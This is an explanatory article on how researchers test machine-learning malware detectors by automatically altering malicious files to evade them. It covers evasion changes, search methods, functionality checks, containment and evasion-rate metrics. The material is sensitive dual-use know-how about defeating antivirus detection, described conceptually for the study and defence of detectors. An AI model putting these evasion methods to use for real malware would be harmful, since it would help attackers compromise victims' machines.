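# Automated Adversarial Testing of Machine-Learning Malware Detectors

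## What a learning-based malware detector does and why it is attacked to test it

Automated adversarial testing measures how well antivirus software detects malicious files that an attacker keeps changing to avoid detection. Malware, short for malicious software, includes programs that steal passwords, encrypt a victim's files for ransom or give a stranger control of the machine. Antivirus products have long recognised such programs by signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts extract from known samples. Signatures are quick to check but usually miss malware unlike anything analysts have seen. Vendors therefore added learning-based detectors, which are statistical models that learn from large collections of files labelled malicious or benign and can then classify new files.

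In an adversarial test, testers alter malicious files to make the detector misclassify them. One altered file proves little, so they use a testing framework, which is software that alters the files, queries the detector, checks that the files still work and records the results.

### From a file to a verdict

A learning-based detector converts a file into numbers, computes a score from them and compares the score with a threshold. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write the conversion as a function φ, the feature mapping, that turns a file z into a list of numbers x = φ(z), the feature vector. A second function scores how well x fits the class "malicious". With a threshold of 0.9, the detector blocks a file that scores 0.95 and lets one that scores 0.85 run.

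In the older kind of detector, experts decide what the numbers stand for. For example, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of EMBER, a public collection of features and file data that many researchers use. This version reduces a Windows program to 2,568 numbers. They include the file's size, how random its bytes look, which of 76 text strings and patterns occur in it, whether its digital signature is self-signed, and 88 entries for errors and warnings that come up when software tries to parse it.

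Joyce and colleagues then trained a model of boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They trained it on 2.6 million files from one year and tested it on 606,000 from the following twelve weeks. The labels came from the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning site VirusTotal. A file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as benign if none did on a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. The model therefore learns to reproduce the later consensus of other antivirus products, which is a decent stand-in for the truth, but it can miss malware that those products also miss.

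Other detectors use a neural network that takes in the file's raw bytes and learns during training which patterns matter, without features designed by experts. One much-studied network, MalConv, accepts two million bytes, and another, BBDnn, accepts about 100,000. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same set of about 600,000 Windows files and ranked them on accuracy, how well they held up over time, resistance to altered files, and speed. Boosted trees on EMBER features ranked first overall and trailed the leaders only on speed. This result favours hand-designed features, but the evidence is limited because the trees were the only model of their type in the comparison.

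All of these detectors use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records actions such as opening files and making connections. This can expose behaviour that isn't visible in the stored file, for instance when a program downloads or unpacks its harmful part only after it starts. Dynamic analysis is slower. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.26 seconds per file to extract static features and about 8.1 seconds to emulate a run. Some malware also detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful there. Used alone, dynamic models tend to be less accurate than static ones.

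Commercial products combine these parts. Microsoft lists more than a dozen engines in its Defender Antivirus. Lightweight models on the user's device return a verdict within milliseconds. Suspicious files go to the cloud, where deep networks examine their full contents and other models analyze their behavior in a sandbox. Other engines use expert-written rules or the reputation of a file, web address or email sender.

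Most vendors disclose less than this, so outsiders have to infer how the parts fit together. They usually assume that signatures come first, then a static model, then a dynamic one, in order of increasing computation. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built such a chain, called OBELISK, and gave its static model two thresholds. A file that scores below the lower threshold passes as benign, one that scores above the upper threshold is classified as malicious, and only the uncertain files in between go on to the slow dynamic stage.

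Testing only a product's static model can make the product look weaker than it is, because its signatures may catch an altered file that the model misses. It can also make the product look stronger, because an attacker may concentrate on the files that get past all of the product's checks. In OBELISK, a file that falls below the lower threshold never reaches the dynamic stage. When the researchers set that threshold high to save time, fooling the static model was enough to defeat the system.

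### False alarms and the operating point

The false positive rate is the share of benign files that a detector flags as malicious. At a rate of 1%, a million benign files produce 10,000 false alarms. Whoever runs the detector decides how many false alarms are tolerable and sets the threshold accordingly. This setting is called the operating point. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more malware through.

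A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Joyce and colleagues trained boosted trees that caught 94.48% of malicious files at a 1% false positive rate. They add that many detection tasks require a rate below 0.1%, which would still mean up to 1,000 false alarms per million benign files.

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, explain why vendors are cautious about flagging files. Nearly every file on a customer's computer is benign, so even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm the user with warnings. But if the threshold is 0.9, a file that scores 0.7 is allowed to run, even though the model rates it closer to malware than to ordinary software. An attacker who starts with a detected file therefore only has to lower its score below the threshold, which is much easier than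 making malware look harmless.

Research tests commonly set the false positive rate at 1%. Any altered file that evades a model at that setting would also evade it at 0.1%, where the threshold is higher. A test at 1% therefore overstates how well a detector running at 0.1% resists evasion.

### Why ordinary accuracy says little about an opponent

Developers normally evaluate a model on files they held back from training. The score measures how well the model handles files like those it was trained on. This method relies on the assumption that the files do not depend on the model. An attacker breaks that assumption by submitting a file, looking at the verdict, changing the file and trying again.

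Anderson and colleagues describe the weakness as modelling error. A model only approximates the true probability that a file is malicious, and for some files the approximation is poor. If such files are rare in ordinary data, the errors barely lower the model's measured accuracy, but an attacker searches for them and needs to find only one.

The *EXE-Bench* results show how much a detector's accuracy and its resistance to altered programs can differ. *EXE-Bench* measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. To measure resistance, it altered programs by increasing amounts, recorded the detection rate at each amount, and condensed the curve into a second number between 0 and 1.

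| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary files | Resistance to altered files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn (raw bytes, short input) | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv (raw bytes, long input) | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 (file treated as a picture) | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Accuracy alone gives no basis for choosing between the first and third rows. The second column also needs careful interpretation. Ponte and colleagues suspect that BBDnn does well partly because it reads so little of the file that it misses much of the added content. A method that changed the part it does read might lower the score.

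Files collected in the wild provide similar evidence. The EMBER2024 collection includes 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first. On the usual test files, the general model scored 0.997 for area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that rewards finding malware without raising false alarms. When Joyce and colleagues replaced the usual malware with the missed files, the score fell to 0.572. Part of that drop occurred because the measure falls whenever malicious files make up a smaller share of the test set, as they did here. But the same model scored 0.899 on malware from families absent from its training data, where malicious files were rarer still, so the missed files really are harder to detect. Nobody knows how many of their makers had tuned them to evade a detector, which is a reason to run tests that alter files deliberately and record the changes.

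### Real files and the numbers that describe them

The problem space consists of real files, and the feature space consists of the numerical descriptions of those files that the model receives. A tester can attack in either space, but the results are not equally useful.

With pictures, there is little difference between changing the numbers a model reads and changing the picture itself, because an attacker can change any pixel independently and the result is still a picture. Researchers usually limit the change to a small distance from the original so that the picture looks the same to a person. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) contrasts this with malware, where attacks generally take place in the problem space, meaning that they change the program itself.

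A program's feature vector cannot be reliably converted back into a file. Many files can share one vector, and some vectors, such as one that combines a file size of zero with a hundred imported functions, match no possible file. Changing one feature can also change others, because an inserted element may require supporting elements. Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of the altered file as x + δ + η, where x is the original feature vector, δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η is the side effect, which the attacker generally cannot compute in advance.

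The altered program must also still run and do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so testers rely on a functionality check, which runs both versions through a set of tests and compares the outcomes. Appearance hardly constrains the attacker, because a program can grow by megabytes without its user noticing. A limit on the size of the change, which is natural for images, is therefore a poor guide to what a real attacker would do. Pierazzi and colleagues also require that the file seem plausible to a human analyst and that the changes survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of unused code.

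They also prove that an attack on real files can exist only if a matching attack exists in the feature space, but the reverse does not hold. A successful feature-space attack in a published test therefore shows only that a working file might exist.

Hu and Tan (2017) introduced MalGAN, an early and much-cited system, in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*. They represented each program as a vector of 160 yes-or-no features, each indicating whether the program called a particular system function. One neural network learned to imitate the target detector from its verdicts, while a second learned which features to add to a malicious program's vector so that the imitation would classify it as benign. MalGAN only added features, because removing a function call could break the program. The detection rate of a random forest, a model that combines the votes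 of many decision trees, fell from 95.38% to 0.19%. For four of the six detectors, the rate fell to zero. These results show that the small models were brittle, but not how many real files would have evaded them, because Hu and Tan altered only the vectors and built no working programs from them.

### What the tester knows

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including the model's parameters and training data. With black-box access, the tester submits files and sees only a score or a verdict. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the features but not the parameters.

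Published labels do not always follow this scheme. Anderson and colleagues call an attack "white-box" if the detector reveals its score, which would be a black-box attack under NIST's definition. Hu and Tan call their attack black-box, although they assume the attacker knows the feature list. It is therefore worth checking what information the tester had.

A vendor testing its own detector has white-box access because it owns the model. This access is useful because, according to NIST, white-box tests show how a system performs in the worst case. An outside auditor's access depends on what the vendor shares. An auditor who only buys the product can run black-box tests, one who also receives the feature definitions or signatures can run grey-box tests, and one who receives the model itself can run white-box tests.

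It is harder to say how much a criminal knows about the detector. Hu and Tan thought of malware authors as working in a black box, since vendors build their models into antivirus software or keep them on their own servers. That holds for a model on a server, but it is less safe for anything the vendor installs on the customer's machine, where an attacker can take it apart. For this reason, Ponte and colleagues consider the theft of signatures realistic and the theft of a static model plausible, which would put a capable criminal in the grey box.

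The researchers altered 700 malicious files and sent them through the OBELISK chain. In its standard configuration, the signature layer stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know the signatures and about 25% when the attacker did. The result of a black-box test would have included protection that is lost once attackers learn the signatures.

### From the first studies to the benchmarks of 2026

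Automated evasion studies became common around 2017. A year earlier, in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) had randomly mutated malicious PDF documents, kept the versions that still behaved maliciously, and found evasive variants for all 500 of their starting files. MalGAN appeared in 2017. In 2018 Anderson and colleagues released an open framework for altering Windows programs that needed only the detector's yes-or-no verdict and learned by trial and error which changes tended to work. They meant it both to expose a detector's weaknesses and to supply material for retraining, and retraining on evasive ransomware cut the success of a fresh attack from 12% to 8%. Those rates were much lower than MalGAN's, but the attack altered actual files with no knowledge of the detector's features. Even so, the researchers could not guarantee that every altered file still worked.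 The first EMBER dataset, also from 2018, gave researchers common training data, and the formal account of the problem space followed in 2019. Comparison remained difficult because each team chose its own files, thresholds and attacks. *EXE-Bench* addressed that in July 2026 by putting 30 detectors through the same tests, and in September the OBELISK study extended the method from single models to 37 configurations of a complete detection chain.

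## How an automated testing framework is built

A testing framework alters a file repeatedly, using the detector's output for each version to guide the next change. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, reduce the core of this loop to a set of permitted changes and a search procedure that picks among them. They require the changes to suit the type of file under test, preserve what the file does, need no human help, and be fine enough to reach blind spots that are hard to find. Designers also choose the starting files, the type of attacker to simulate, how to check functionality, and when to stop. Any of these choices can change the measured evasion rate even if the detector stays the same.

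### The starting set

Testers should begin with malware that the detector already catches, since a file it misses already evades it. For *MAB-MALWARE*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) drew 5,000 Windows programs at random from VirusTotal. They kept only files that more than 80% of the site's products flagged and that behaved maliciously in a sandbox. These conditions ensure that the samples are working malware, but they also select for well-known files, so the results may not carry over to new malware that few products recognise.

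Unless a framework first filters out malware that the detector already misses, ordinary misses can be counted as evasions. In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) sampled 500 files from a collection of which the neural network MalConv caught only 69% unaltered. After alteration it caught as little as 4%, a large fall, but from about 69% rather than 100%.

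Comparing detectors on different sets of malware can be misleading. Suppose one model catches nearly all the malware in a set and another catches only the most blatant files. If testers attack each model on the files it catches, the weaker model may look harder to evade, because its files start far above the detection threshold. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) therefore restricts the comparison to malware that every model detects at the same false positive rate. This excludes the malware that the weaker model misses, so testers also need to report that model's ordinary detection rate.

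Detectors perform badly on files from a different period than their training data, which makes an attack look more effective than it is. *Tarallo* (Digregorio and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses malware from about the same period as its detector's training data, and *EXE-Bench* (Ponte and colleagues) also uses files from the training period. *EXE-Bench* leaves out any packed program, whose contents stay compressed or encrypted until the program runs, because altering it can corrupt it. So the test doesn't cover packing, a disguise that malware authors use heavily.

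Slow detectors limit how many files can be tested. Song and colleagues cut their set to 1,000 files for commercial products, as did *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which tested the MalGuise attack. With 1,000 files, a measured evasion rate of 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. With 100 files, as in many Android tests, the margin is about ten points, so small differences between two detectors aren't meaningful.

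### The assumed attacker

A testing framework simulates an attacker, and its designers should state what kind. Song and colleagues assume an attacker who wants a malicious file judged benign, cannot tamper with the detector's training, and sees only the detector's verdicts, for a limited number of attempts. The attacker may change the file as much as they like, provided it still works.

A framework can give the attacker more information than its stated assumptions allow. The 2018 framework of Anderson and colleagues used only the target model's verdicts as feedback, but *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) points out that the framework's learning algorithm represented each file with the same features as the target model, so the attack was not purely black-box. This extra knowledge makes a detector look weaker against outside attackers than it is.

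Researchers have usually tested complete products by building altered files against a single model and then trying them on the whole system. This simulates an attacker who knows nothing about the other layers. In their study of the OBELISK chain, Ponte and colleagues instead defined a series of attackers, from one who knows nothing about the system to ones who know its structure and some of its components in detail. Better-informed attackers evaded detection more often and also slowed the system down. Testing a single model cannot reveal that slowdown.

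Ponte and colleagues did not attack the dynamic stage directly because they judged that no effective method was available. *Tarallo*, published a year earlier, describes an attack on detectors of that type, so the OBELISK results may overstate the robustness of this last layer.

### The permitted changes

Most frameworks for testing malware detectors draw on three classes of change:

- **Added content that never runs.** The file carries extra material that plays no part in its execution. This is cheap and seldom breaks anything, and it can sway a static model that reads the whole file.
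- **Equivalent rewriting of code.** Other instructions with the same effect replace some of the originals. The model then reads different code, but mistakes are more likely to break the program.
- **Altered run-time traces.** The program makes additional harmless requests to the operating system, so the record of its behaviour looks different. This class is aimed at dynamic analysis.

A test can find only the weaknesses that its changes to a file expose. Every attack in *EXE-Bench* adds or overwrites content, and none rewrites code, so a high resistance score in that benchmark is little evidence that a detector can withstand rewritten code. Ponte and colleagues left out some published attacks because they depend on expensive commercial software, and others because they are known to corrupt files.

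Crude changes cause a different distortion because they can alter features that the attack doesn't count. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) re-ran an attack by Pierazzi and colleagues that transplants whole pieces of benign Android apps into malicious ones. Against one detector, the attack estimated that it had changed 5.0 features per app on average, but the finished apps differed in 20.7. The estimate missed most of these side effects, which Pierazzi and colleagues had written as η. Scano and colleagues made smaller, more targeted changes and needed to change 6.2 features on average across two detectors.

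### Two designs for the search

The simplest search picks changes at random. Every framework needs it as a baseline for checking whether a more sophisticated search finds anything that random picking would not.

Song and colleagues' framework, MAB-Malware, is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has a limited number of plays on slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide them between untried machines and ones that have paid before. In MAB-Malware, each machine is one permitted change paired with the content it uses. The framework counts each machine's successes and failures and turns the counts into a probability distribution for its true payout. At every step, it draws a random value from each distribution and plays the machine with the highest value. A machine with few plays has a wide distribution, so it still gets chosen occasionally. When some content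 succeeds, it becomes a separate machine available for the next file.

This design treats changes as independent, whereas the 2018 framework tried to learn good sequences. Song and colleagues justify this by noting that most successes needed only one or two changes. In their tests, the older framework's learning did no better than choosing changes at random. They blame the huge number of possible sequences and a reward that went to every change in a successful file, including the useless ones.

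MAB-Malware avoids the second problem by reducing each successful file to the changes it needs to evade detection. It removes the changes one at a time and resubmits the file. If the file still evades detection, the change was redundant. MAB-Malware then tries to replace each remaining change with a smaller version, and credits only the changes left after both steps.

The reduction also helps explain why the detector failed. If changing one byte is enough to evade detection, the detector was probably matching an exact fingerprint of the file. If evasion requires a large addition, the likelier cause is the shift in the file's overall mix of bytes. Nearly all successes against two research models required large additions. Against three anonymised commercial products, 33, 32 and 3 files evaded detection after a one-byte change, which suggests that the products had been catching those files by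 fingerprint. The rules that link changes to causes come from open-source detectors, so for commercial products the diagnosis is an informed guess.

Demetrio and colleagues built their optimiser, GAMMA, to find how much a file must grow to evade detection. It changes a file only by adding content from benign programs. A genetic algorithm maintains ten candidate mixtures of this content. It scores them, keeps the best, recombines their parts and makes a few random changes. The score, which the algorithm minimises, is the detector's output plus λ times the number of bytes added, where λ is a weight the tester sets.

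The weight λ changes the result a great deal. With 500 queries per file and the smallest λ, boosted trees caught 14% of the altered files, which had grown by 1.2 megabytes on average. With the largest λ, they caught 57%, and the average growth was 356 kilobytes. An evasion rate is therefore hard to interpret without the accompanying file growth, and Demetrio and colleagues were right to report both.

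| | MAB-Malware | GAMMA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Bandit over independent changes | Genetic algorithm over mixtures of content |
| Changes | Added content, code rewriting and others | Added content only |
| Answer needed | Verdict | Score or verdict |
| After a success | Removes whatever was unnecessary | Goes on shrinking the addition |
| Functionality | Sandbox run on the final file | Assumed from the design |

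Song and colleagues also compared MAB-Malware with GAMMA, which received only verdicts. MAB-Malware evaded MalConv with 97.7% of files and boosted trees with 74.4%, compared with 63.6% and 50.0% for GAMMA. Song and colleagues developed MAB-Malware themselves, and their results contrast with those of Demetrio and colleagues, whose verdict-only attack left MalConv catching just 4% to 6% of files. The two groups used different files, trained models and settings. These differences are enough to explain the gap, and they show why evasion rates reported without test conditions are hard to compare across studies.

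Later researchers retested these ideas. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* describes a search that reached 90% evasion on the files used to select its settings but only 54% on new files. Choosing randomly among the same changes reached 37%, so learning added about 17 percentage points, much less than the 90% figure implies. Against eight commercial products, files from the random search did better, evading detection 11.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.3% for files from the trained search. MAB-Malware evaded boosted trees 76% of the time, close to the original claim, but evaded the commercial products only 2.6% of the time. Tuning a search to one research model evidently does not make it effective against other detectors.

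In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues reused GAMMA's optimiser to trace how detection declines as the attack gets stronger. They set λ to zero so that the attack adds as much as it can. Before the search begins, DroidBreaker discards changes that break the app or hardly move the detector's score. In one experiment, this cut the candidates from about 14,400 to 3,100.

### What the detector answers

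A detector's score shows whether a search is getting closer to evasion, which a verdict doesn't. Demetrio and colleagues found that their attack evaded detection about as often with verdicts alone as with scores. Boosted trees still caught 21% of altered files when the attack used only verdicts and 500 queries, and 22% when it used scores and a middling λ. The verdict-only files were larger, with about 830 kilobytes added, compared with 640. So a vendor that hides its scores gains little protection from this attack, and a tester who lacks them can still learn a good deal.

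Designers must also decide which part of a product to test. Song and colleagues tested the static engines of commercial products and reached evasion rates of 32% to 48%. When they then ran 30 altered ransomware files that had passed the static engines, two of the three products blocked them at launch. The third let all 30 encrypt the machine's files, but its online version detected every one. Reporting only the static result would have exaggerated the danger to customers with an internet connection.

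The framework also needs a rule for errors. A detector may fail to parse a malformed file, or a sandbox may crash, but a product still has to return a decision. If the framework counts every unflagged file as an evasion, damaged files inflate the evasion rate. It is safer to record errors as a separate category and report their number.

### Checking that the altered file still works

An altered file that no longer runs is harmless, and counting it as an evasion makes the detector look worse than it is. Because no general procedure can determine whether two programs behave identically, designers either argue that their changes preserve the program's behavior or run the altered files to check.

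Demetrio and colleagues argue that the content they add cannot alter a program's behaviour because it never runs. Relying on this argument instead of sandbox runs saves a lot of time, since the tester must restore the machine to its pre-infection state after each run. They estimate that GAMMA could make 1,400 queries in the time that a rival method, which ran every variant in a sandbox, needed for 100.

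The argument that changes are safe by design holds only if the software makes them correctly. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* tested individual changes from four frameworks on 100 programs each. The simplest form of added content left 99 or 100 programs intact in every framework. Another form left 98 intact in one framework but only 4 in that of Anderson and colleagues. MAB-Malware's changes left between 75 and 100 intact. GAMMA was not in the comparison, so the claim that its changes are safe still rests on its design. Song and colleagues had earlier reported that 96% of files survived one of their changes, against 37% for the 2018 framework. That casts doubt on any evasion rate obtained with the older software if nobody checked that the modified files still worked.

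The researchers used benign programs because malware may detect the sandbox and behave differently there. They ran each program three times before the change and three times after, and compared the system calls, the processes started and the types of action. Checking changes one at a time takes few resources and shows which change caused the damage, but it cannot reveal damage that appears only when several changes are combined in one file.

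Android research shows most clearly how far a weak check can mislead. An attacker has to unpack an app, alter it and package it again. Many researchers then ran a smoke test, which in this field means confirming that the app repackages and installs. This test never starts the app, so it cannot detect a crash at launch or a malicious function that has stopped working. Some teams also launched the app or searched its logs for errors. But malicious code often runs in the background without changing the screen or writing to the log, so an app can pass these checks even if that code no longer works. Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks and found that none included a reliable check that the app's behaviour was preserved.

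For its run-time comparison, DroidBreaker installs the original app on a real phone, operates it in a fixed pattern for four minutes and records its calls to security-relevant system functions, then does the same with the altered app. The altered app passes if it has no fatal errors, the injected code stays dormant and every function in the original's record also appears in the altered app's record. Scano and colleagues applied the successive checks to their own attack and three others, including ADE, a 2020 attack whose makers had published their altered apps, and AdvDroidZero, a black-box attack from 2023.

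| Attack | Repackages and installs | Runs without fatal errors | Same recorded behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, partly repaired | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, fully repaired | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

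All of ADE's apps passed the smoke test, but only 8 of 50 kept their behaviour. Excluding non-working apps also lowers published success rates. Against one detector, AdvDroidZero's rate falls from 84% to about 48%, and DroidBreaker's falls from 94% to 86%. Scano and colleagues calculated the lower rates by multiplying each success rate by the average share of working apps, which assumes that evasive apps break as often as the rest.

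The comparison can both report false failures and miss real ones. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures occurred because the recording tool could not follow certain code, and the other two came from apps that break when repackaged, even without alteration. Four minutes may also be too short to trigger the malicious function in either version, in which case the records match even if the alteration broke the function. Scano and colleagues were also judging competitors' software. They had to repair some of it first, but the repairs worked in the competitors' favour.

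Repeated runs also help because malware does not behave the same way every time. Its behaviour can vary with the network, the machine's load or deliberate randomness. If each version is run only once, this variation can look like damage caused by the alteration. Digregorio and colleagues ran each original five times and kept only the behaviour common to all the runs. They ran the altered file five times and pooled everything it did. The altered file passed if the pool contained all of the common behaviour, and 89% of files passed. They call this figure a lower bound, since chance may account for some of the failures. But the rule is also lenient, because an altered file can pass even if it shows the common behaviour in only one of its five runs.

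Random interaction is an alternative that requires fewer resources. In tests for *PAD* (2023), a tool tapped through altered Android apps at random and compared their activity with that of the originals. The activity matched for 65 of 89 apps from one collection and 58 of 84 from another. Random tapping explores little of an app, so neither a match nor a mismatch is strong evidence of whether the alteration preserved the app's behavior.

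These studies favour running the original and altered files several times, comparing their behaviour, and publishing the share of altered files that still behave like the originals. When a report mentions only installation or describes its changes as safe by design, its evasion rate is best read as an upper limit on the attack's success rate.

### When to stop and what to record

Most frameworks stop after a fixed number of queries. GAMMA's limit ranged from 10 to 510, and it also stopped after five rounds without improvement. DroidBreaker's limit was 40. A low limit can make a detector look strong. On apps from 2020 to 2022, AdvDroidZero evaded one detector 10% of the time after 10 queries, 16% after 20, 27% after 30 and 31% after 40. A test limited to 10 queries would have reported a third of the rate at 40, which was still climbing. DroidBreaker's rate rose only from 95% to 96% over the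 same range, so more queries would hardly have raised it. Testers should report the evasion rate across the whole range of queries, because that shows whether it had levelled off before the search reached its limit.

The rule for when to stop testing a file also matters. Stopping at the first evasion gives the quickest estimate of the evasion rate. MAB-Malware continues in order to find the cause of the evasion, and GAMMA continues in order to find a smaller evasive file. The extra queries give developers information they can use.

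The log should let another person repeat the test and recalculate the result. It needs to include the original file, each change, the detector's version and output, the number of queries and the result of the functionality check, with build failures, broken files and evasions recorded separately. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues saved every altered file, including those that failed to evade, and replayed them on the other detectors so they could test models that were too slow to attack directly. They acknowledge that the replay overstated the slow models' robustness, because files tuned to one model are usually less effective against another.

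Scano and colleagues reviewed ten teams' work and found that none had released the code for its functionality check. When they ran the original software of Pierazzi and colleagues, it built only 4 of 100 apps because two of its components had become incompatible.

### Containment

The test files are live malware, and a successful test produces malware that is harder to detect. Song and colleagues used 20 virtual machines, which are simulated computers that an operator can wipe and restore, and ran each antivirus product on its own machine. They sent all network traffic to a simulated internet service so that the malware could not spread to other computers.

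They also refused to upload altered files to VirusTotal. Many vendors retrain their models on files from the site, and a batch of artificial variants could distort that training. Uploading also spoils the measurement, because once vendors have the files, a later test of the same files measures how fast the vendors reacted. Demetrio and colleagues did upload 200 altered files, and Scano and colleagues let their search query the site up to ten times per app. The site let both teams easily test all its products at once. A tester who wants to keep the altered files private has to install the products locally, which makes tests slower and smaller.

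Teams also differ over what to publish. Song and colleagues planned to share their framework and altered files with researchers on request. Scano and colleagues released their attack code under a licence that forbids harmful use, because they thought others needed it to check results and build defences. Such a licence will not stop criminals, but publishing the code lets honest testers find errors like those Scano and colleagues found in earlier work.

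Isolation can make the functionality check unreliable. Malware that has to download its harmful part from a real server may do nothing on a simulated network, and malware that recognises a virtual machine may stay inactive. The original and the altered file then match because neither does anything. Scano and colleagues used a physical phone partly for this reason. Testers who use virtual machines can at least follow Song and colleagues, who started only with files that showed malicious behaviour inside the isolated environment.

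## What the tests measure

A complete log records the detector's verdict on each file before and after alteration, and the result of the functionality check. Testers summarize the log in a few numbers, mainly the evasion rate, which is the share of initially detected malicious files that pass as benign after alteration and still work. Published tests don't all calculate the rate this way, so two teams could report quite different rates from the same log.

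### The evasion rate and its denominator

Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files. A tester alters those 900, and the detector now labels 450 of them benign. Only 360 of the 450 still work.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate before the attack | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Raw rate, broken files included | 450 / 900 | 50% |
| Evasion rate | 360 / 900 | 40% |
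| Working evasions as a share of all files | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |
| Detection rate under attack | 540 / 1,000 | 54% |

The raw rate is too high because it includes 90 broken files that could not do harm. The evasion rate excludes them. Its 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance in which files the tester drew, is about 37% to 43%.

The last row gives the detection rate under attack, which is the share of malware the detector would still stop if every attacker used this method. The evasion rate measures only the effect of the alterations. The detector missed 100 files before any were altered and another 360 afterward, which leaves 540 detected. That total includes the 90 broken files, since an attacker who ruins a file can only fall back on the original, which the detector catches. Testers should report both rates, because a detector that caught only 100 of the 1,000 files and still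 caught all of them after alteration would have a perfect evasion rate of 0% but stop only a tenth of the malware.

Papers use different denominators for the evasion rate. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), which tested five attacks on Windows programs, divides by the number of files the classifier judged correctly before the attack. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) does the same. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) divides by the number of all files submitted. In the example, dividing by all files lowers the rate from 40% to 36%, and the gap widens as the detector misses more malware before the attack.

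*PhantomCall* (2026) reports both the share of detected files that evade and the share of those evading files that keep their original behaviour. In the example, these are 50% and 80%, which multiply to give the evasion rate of 40%. This is the most useful form because readers can see how much of the raw rate came from broken files.

Files can also drop out of the denominator partway through a test. Some defences add a second model that looks for signs of tampering. When it flags a file that the main model would pass, the system can either block the file or set it aside for further analysis. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, attacked several such defences for Android. One attack on PAD, a 2023 defence, succeeded 3.32% of the time when the system blocked flagged files. When it set them aside and the researchers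 didn't count them, the same attack succeeded 100% of the time. The second model had flagged 96.68% of the files and all the rest evaded detection, so neither rate can be interpreted without the share of files left out.

Altering malware sometimes causes a detector to catch a file it had missed. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), a model trained on EMBER features judged 218 files benign before alteration and malicious afterward. A tester who alters every file, including those the detector missed, would credit the detector with these catches, even though a real attacker would send the original.

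Some researchers also count partial progress. The Linux study treats an altered file as adversarial even if it only lowers the detector's confidence, and it reports the average drop in confidence alongside the evasion rate. That average can show whether an unsuccessful search was making progress. It shouldn't replace the evasion rate, because a file whose score falls from 0.99 to 0.91 is still blocked at a threshold of 0.9.

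### Detection at rising budgets

An evasion rate holds only for the budget at which the tester measured it. Testers therefore repeat the attack at several budgets and plot the detection rate against them. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues define the detection rate of a detector f at budget ε as

DR(ε) = (1/|D|) · Σᵢ 1[ f(x′ᵢ) = 1 and d(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ ε ]

D is the set of altered malicious files and |D| is its size. Each x′ᵢ is the altered version of an original file xᵢ, and f(x′ᵢ) = 1 means that the detector classifies it as malicious. The distance d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into the other. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the altered files within the budget that the detector still catches.

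The formula gives wrong results if a tester applies it to one fixed batch of altered files at every budget. Suppose the detector catches a file that differs from its original by one megabyte. At a budget of half a megabyte, the file would count as 0, as if it had evaded, and at two megabytes it would count as 1, so the curve would rise as the attacker got stronger. Ponte and colleagues avoid this by defining the altered files as ones "computed with a budget ε", so each budget has its own batch.

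Running the attack separately at every budget takes a lot of computation. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used checklist written mainly for image classifiers, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that one run is enough if the attack looks for the smallest change that works. The tester records how large a change each file needed and works out the whole curve from that list.

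To compress the curve into a single number, Ponte and colleagues take the area under it:

R(f) = ∫ DR(ε) dε

They then divide by the area for a perfect detector, which catches every file up to the largest change any attack made. A score of 1 means the detector caught every file at every budget, and 0 means it caught none. In practice they estimate the area from a limited number of attack settings.

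Detectors with very different curves can have the same area under the curve. A detector that catches half of the files at every budget scores 0.5, and so does one that catches all of them up to half the maximum budget and none beyond it. Yet trivial changes defeat the first detector half the time and never defeat the second. *EXE-Bench* contains a less extreme example, in which boosted trees and the network BBDnn had almost the same score, but the network had the higher detection rate only after the attacks had added a few megabytes.

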